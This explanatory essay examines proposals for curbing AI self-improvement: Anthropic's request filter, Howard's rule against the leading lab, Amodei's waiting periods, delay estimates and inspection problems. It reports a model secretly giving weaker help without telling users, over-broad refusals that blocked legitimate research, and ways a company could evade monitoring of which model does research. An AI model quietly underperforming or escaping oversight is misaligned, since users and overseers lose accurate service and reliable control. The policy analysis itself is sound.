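At first the restriction was secret. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original wording, under which Fable 5 would keep answering but give less effective help, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The post suggests that Anthropic may have kept the restriction secret because a visible notice helps attackers, who often try many versions of a request and learn from each failure. But secrecy stopped honest users from reporting mistakes and gave every AI researcher a reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. After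 two days of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

The post also argues that there is probably no clear border between developing frontier models and other AI research, including safety research. One reader reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Mistakes like this are hard to avoid when the target is rare. If 300 of every million requests concern frontier development, a classifier that catches all of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,300 requests, more than three quarters of them harmless.

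Anthropic's examples describe the infrastructure of very large training runs, which makes requests easier to classify because few customers ask about it unless they are working on such a run. A rule based on this infrastructure would cover the chip-layout system when it works on AI chips, and some of what the training-code optimiser does. It might not cover the method proposer, because someone can ask for a new training method and try it on a small model without mentioning a large one.

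Critics objected most to the limits on who could use the model for AI research. In a remark quoted by Futurism, Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect said that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Commenting on the company's apology, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change to visible limits but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether (Willison, 2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* warns that withholding the best model from other laboratories, academics and open-source developers concentrates power by making it harder for them to catch up.

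The restriction could delay runaway self-improvement at a careless competitor, but it can't prevent it at Anthropic, where researchers use the company's best models to build the next ones. It also isn't permanent, because a company can change its safeguards with every model. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted domains and doesn't mention AI development.

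### Howard's opposite rule

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, responded to Anthropic by proposing a rule that would restrict the leading laboratory instead. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree that "THEY must not use it for working on frontier AI", while everyone else would get access to it (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance.

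This rule is attractive because nobody has to sort customers' requests, an inspector has only one company to watch at a time, and the leader's advantage is narrowed instead of protected. The leader bears nearly all of the burden.

But the frontier can still advance. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 on a test and laboratory B's scores 90. B uses A's model to build one that scores 110. B now leads and has to stop using its own best model on frontier work, but A can still use B's model, and builds one that scores 120. Both laboratories obey the rule throughout, yet each model helps to build a better one, so the self-improvement loop runs across two companies instead of inside one. The frontier would stop advancing only if the followers never overtook the leader.

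A leader could also keep its best model out of the rankings by not releasing it. An inspector would therefore have to know about every laboratory's private models, including those of laboratories that didn't seem to be ahead. If the leader refused to comply, the rule would have no effect, since it restricts nobody else.

### A wait before a model works on its successors

Anthropic's newer rule does apply to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a speed limit on self-improvement. The forecaster Eli Lifland quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and gives the response of the AI Futures Project, where he works.

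Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other end, future models might "autonomously build their successor, which in turn builds its successor", without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks no company should do it.

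To draw a line between the two ends, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This waiting period is only a proposal for a law. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports.

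In the company with four specialists, the wait would apply to the script's fifth step, installing a new proposer. Older models could keep doing any kind of AI research, so nobody would have to classify their work. The wait also limits the number of model generations per year. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models work. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six.

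The phrase "significantly greater" is one of two parts of the wording that would cause trouble. If the threshold were a 10 per cent gain on some measure, a company could improve its model by 9 per cent ten times, making it about 2.4 times as good without triggering a waiting period. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

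The other is "enhance the capabilities". During the wait, a company might still want the new model to do safety research, test products or fix ordinary software. If an engineer asks it to repair a program that cleans data, and the company later trains a model on that data, the repair has contributed to the next model. Anthropic's staff would then face the same problem that arises with the classifiers that sort customers' requests. The company could avoid it by keeping the new model out of its research systems entirely for 14 days, but that would delay safety research too.

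### What the delays buy

Lifland's group has estimated how much these measures would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the one for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
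| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second delay is longer than the first because every generation of models arrives late and the lost time adds up. But a company doesn't lose all of that time, because the previous model keeps working. In an Associated Press article carried by *Fortune* (*As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026), Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26 per cent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. During each two-week wait, an older Claude would keep doing that work, so the company would lose only the new model's improvement over the old one. That loss is modest now but would grow if each generation were much better than the last.

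Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research into better methods continues during the delay, and the company can use whatever it finds when training starts. Both judgements can be right, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company's market position while barely changing the date when AI can do AI research by itself.

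So a developer can slow self-improvement more by restricting what new models work on than by a single late start. This gives some support to task segmentation, though it comes from a forecasting model, not from experience. Anthropic announced its wait less than a week before this date in December, so nobody has yet seen how it works in practice.

### What governments and campaigners have asked for

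In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

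The call says AI must remain under human direction but sets no limit on AI that works on AI. Testing before deployment might also miss such a system, because a company could use a method proposer inside its own laboratory for months without selling it. Amodei's proposal would go further by requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally.

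The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, called the leaders' statement an excellent first step and asked for more. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), wants countries to press companies to limit the practice now, until research has made it safe. He attributes the demand to the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk.

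The effect of Brakel's limit would depend on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to the Associated Press article, some leading companies use the term for any AI contribution to better models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The limit would affect most of what AI companies' engineers do every day under the broad definition, but might not yet affect anyone under the narrow one. Aguirre is most alarmed by the autonomous version, which he calls probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

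The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should ban superintelligence outright now and not wait for another warning shot. An advantage over banning the use of AI for AI research is that nobody has to decide whether a piece of code counts as AI research. However, regulators would need a way to tell that a system will be superintelligent before it is finished. If self-improvement speeds up near the end, as it does in most models of a runaway, they would have little time to act after the first clear sign.

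Neither the leaders' call nor Brakel's statement specifies whether narrow systems would be exempt. Amodei's wording restricts only frontier models, so in effect it exempts many narrow systems. A theorem prover trained on formal mathematics would be exempt, as supporters of task segmentation would want. But a method proposer too small to count as a frontier model would also be exempt, and Aguirre's tiers have the same gap. A law that exempted narrow systems would still have to cover those whose products are used in AI development. Inspectors would then need to track how the products are used as well as examine the systems.

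### What an inspector could check

Each rule requires an inspector to verify something different. Another rule to compare is a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland prefers this cap to Amodei's plan to block models that advance faster than their safeguards.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on customers' requests | Anthropic introduced it in June | What each request is for |
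| No frontier work with the top-ranked model | Howard's suggestion | Which laboratory leads, counting private models |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic's experiment | When a model was ready, and who used it for what |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal for a law | The same, and whether the model is significantly better |
| Cap on computing for AI research | Proposal | How much computing went to research |
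| Ban on superintelligence | Proposal | How capable an unfinished system will be |

Almost none of this is visible from outside a company. EM360Tech notes that training runs can be harder to detect than missile silos, and that the same data centres and chips serve both ordinary AI work and frontier development. A satellite can show that a data centre is using a lot of power, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model, let alone whether a person or an AI system chose the training method.

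An inspector inside the company is much better placed to check compliance. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps. Such an evaluator could read the logs that record which model wrote each change to the training code. Searching these logs for a particular model's name takes minutes, but nobody could read every change and judge whether it was self-design or routine maintenance, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

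A rule about which model may do AI research is therefore easier to enforce than one about which tasks count as AI research. But a researcher could still evade it by asking the new model for advice in an ordinary chat window and typing the idea into the research system by hand. The evaluator would find only the researcher's name in the log. A company could cheat this way systematically, though it would have to rely on many employees to keep quiet, and it would lose much of the speed that made the new model worth using.

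Evaluators also learn things they can't publish, as METR did at Anthropic. A foreign government would be unlikely to accept a report that leaves out its best evidence as proof that an American company was obeying a treaty.

For this reason, Brakel asks countries to invest in hardware verification that would let the United States and China check how the other uses its AI chips without trusting its companies. In principle this could support Lifland's cap, because it measures computing and doesn't require anyone to interpret code. An inspector would still have to separate research from customer service, since both run on the same chips, but this distinction is coarser than the one between self-design and calculation. But a cap slows human researchers as much as AI ones, since it would restrain runaway self-improvement by making experiments scarce for everybody. It also gives up task segmentation's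 promise that people can keep most of the benefits of AI while restricting one use of it.

### When one developer refuses

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", accepted the same terms. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it was impossible, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". He also doubted that Anthropic was sincere.

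In July, staff at several AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, among the signatories. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories want a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter doesn't itself set a limit on automated AI development.

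A law in one country could deal with a domestic developer that refuses. The American government has shown it can interrupt the sale of a model. *Fortune* reports that export controls led to the complete suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Internal research is harder to police than sales, but a company with offices, employees and data centres in the country can't easily hide it from inspectors who have a legal right to enter.

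Liability could help where inspection fails. Amodei argues that companies that follow AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Brakel also rejects any liability shield. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but doubts that liability alone would be enough. It is least useful against runaway self-improvement, because a developer has little to fear from a lawsuit if it expects to win everything or if it destroys everything, including the courts.

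Foreign developers are a harder case. When the leaders' call appeared, it had no signatory from the United States or China, the two countries whose companies lead the field. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's estimates apply, a wait of 60 to 90 days in the United States alone would shorten that lead by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The lead would probably survive, and a wait of 14 days would barely reduce it. Waits long enough to stop runaway self-improvement, rather than delay it, would set the United States back by far more than its whole lead.

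This arithmetic explains much of the disagreement about how far to go. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He would therefore use part of the lead to proceed more cautiously and protect the rest with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz accepts that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

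Lifland thinks the lead is much too short for this plan, because he expects learning to build superintelligence safely to take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies start again only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.
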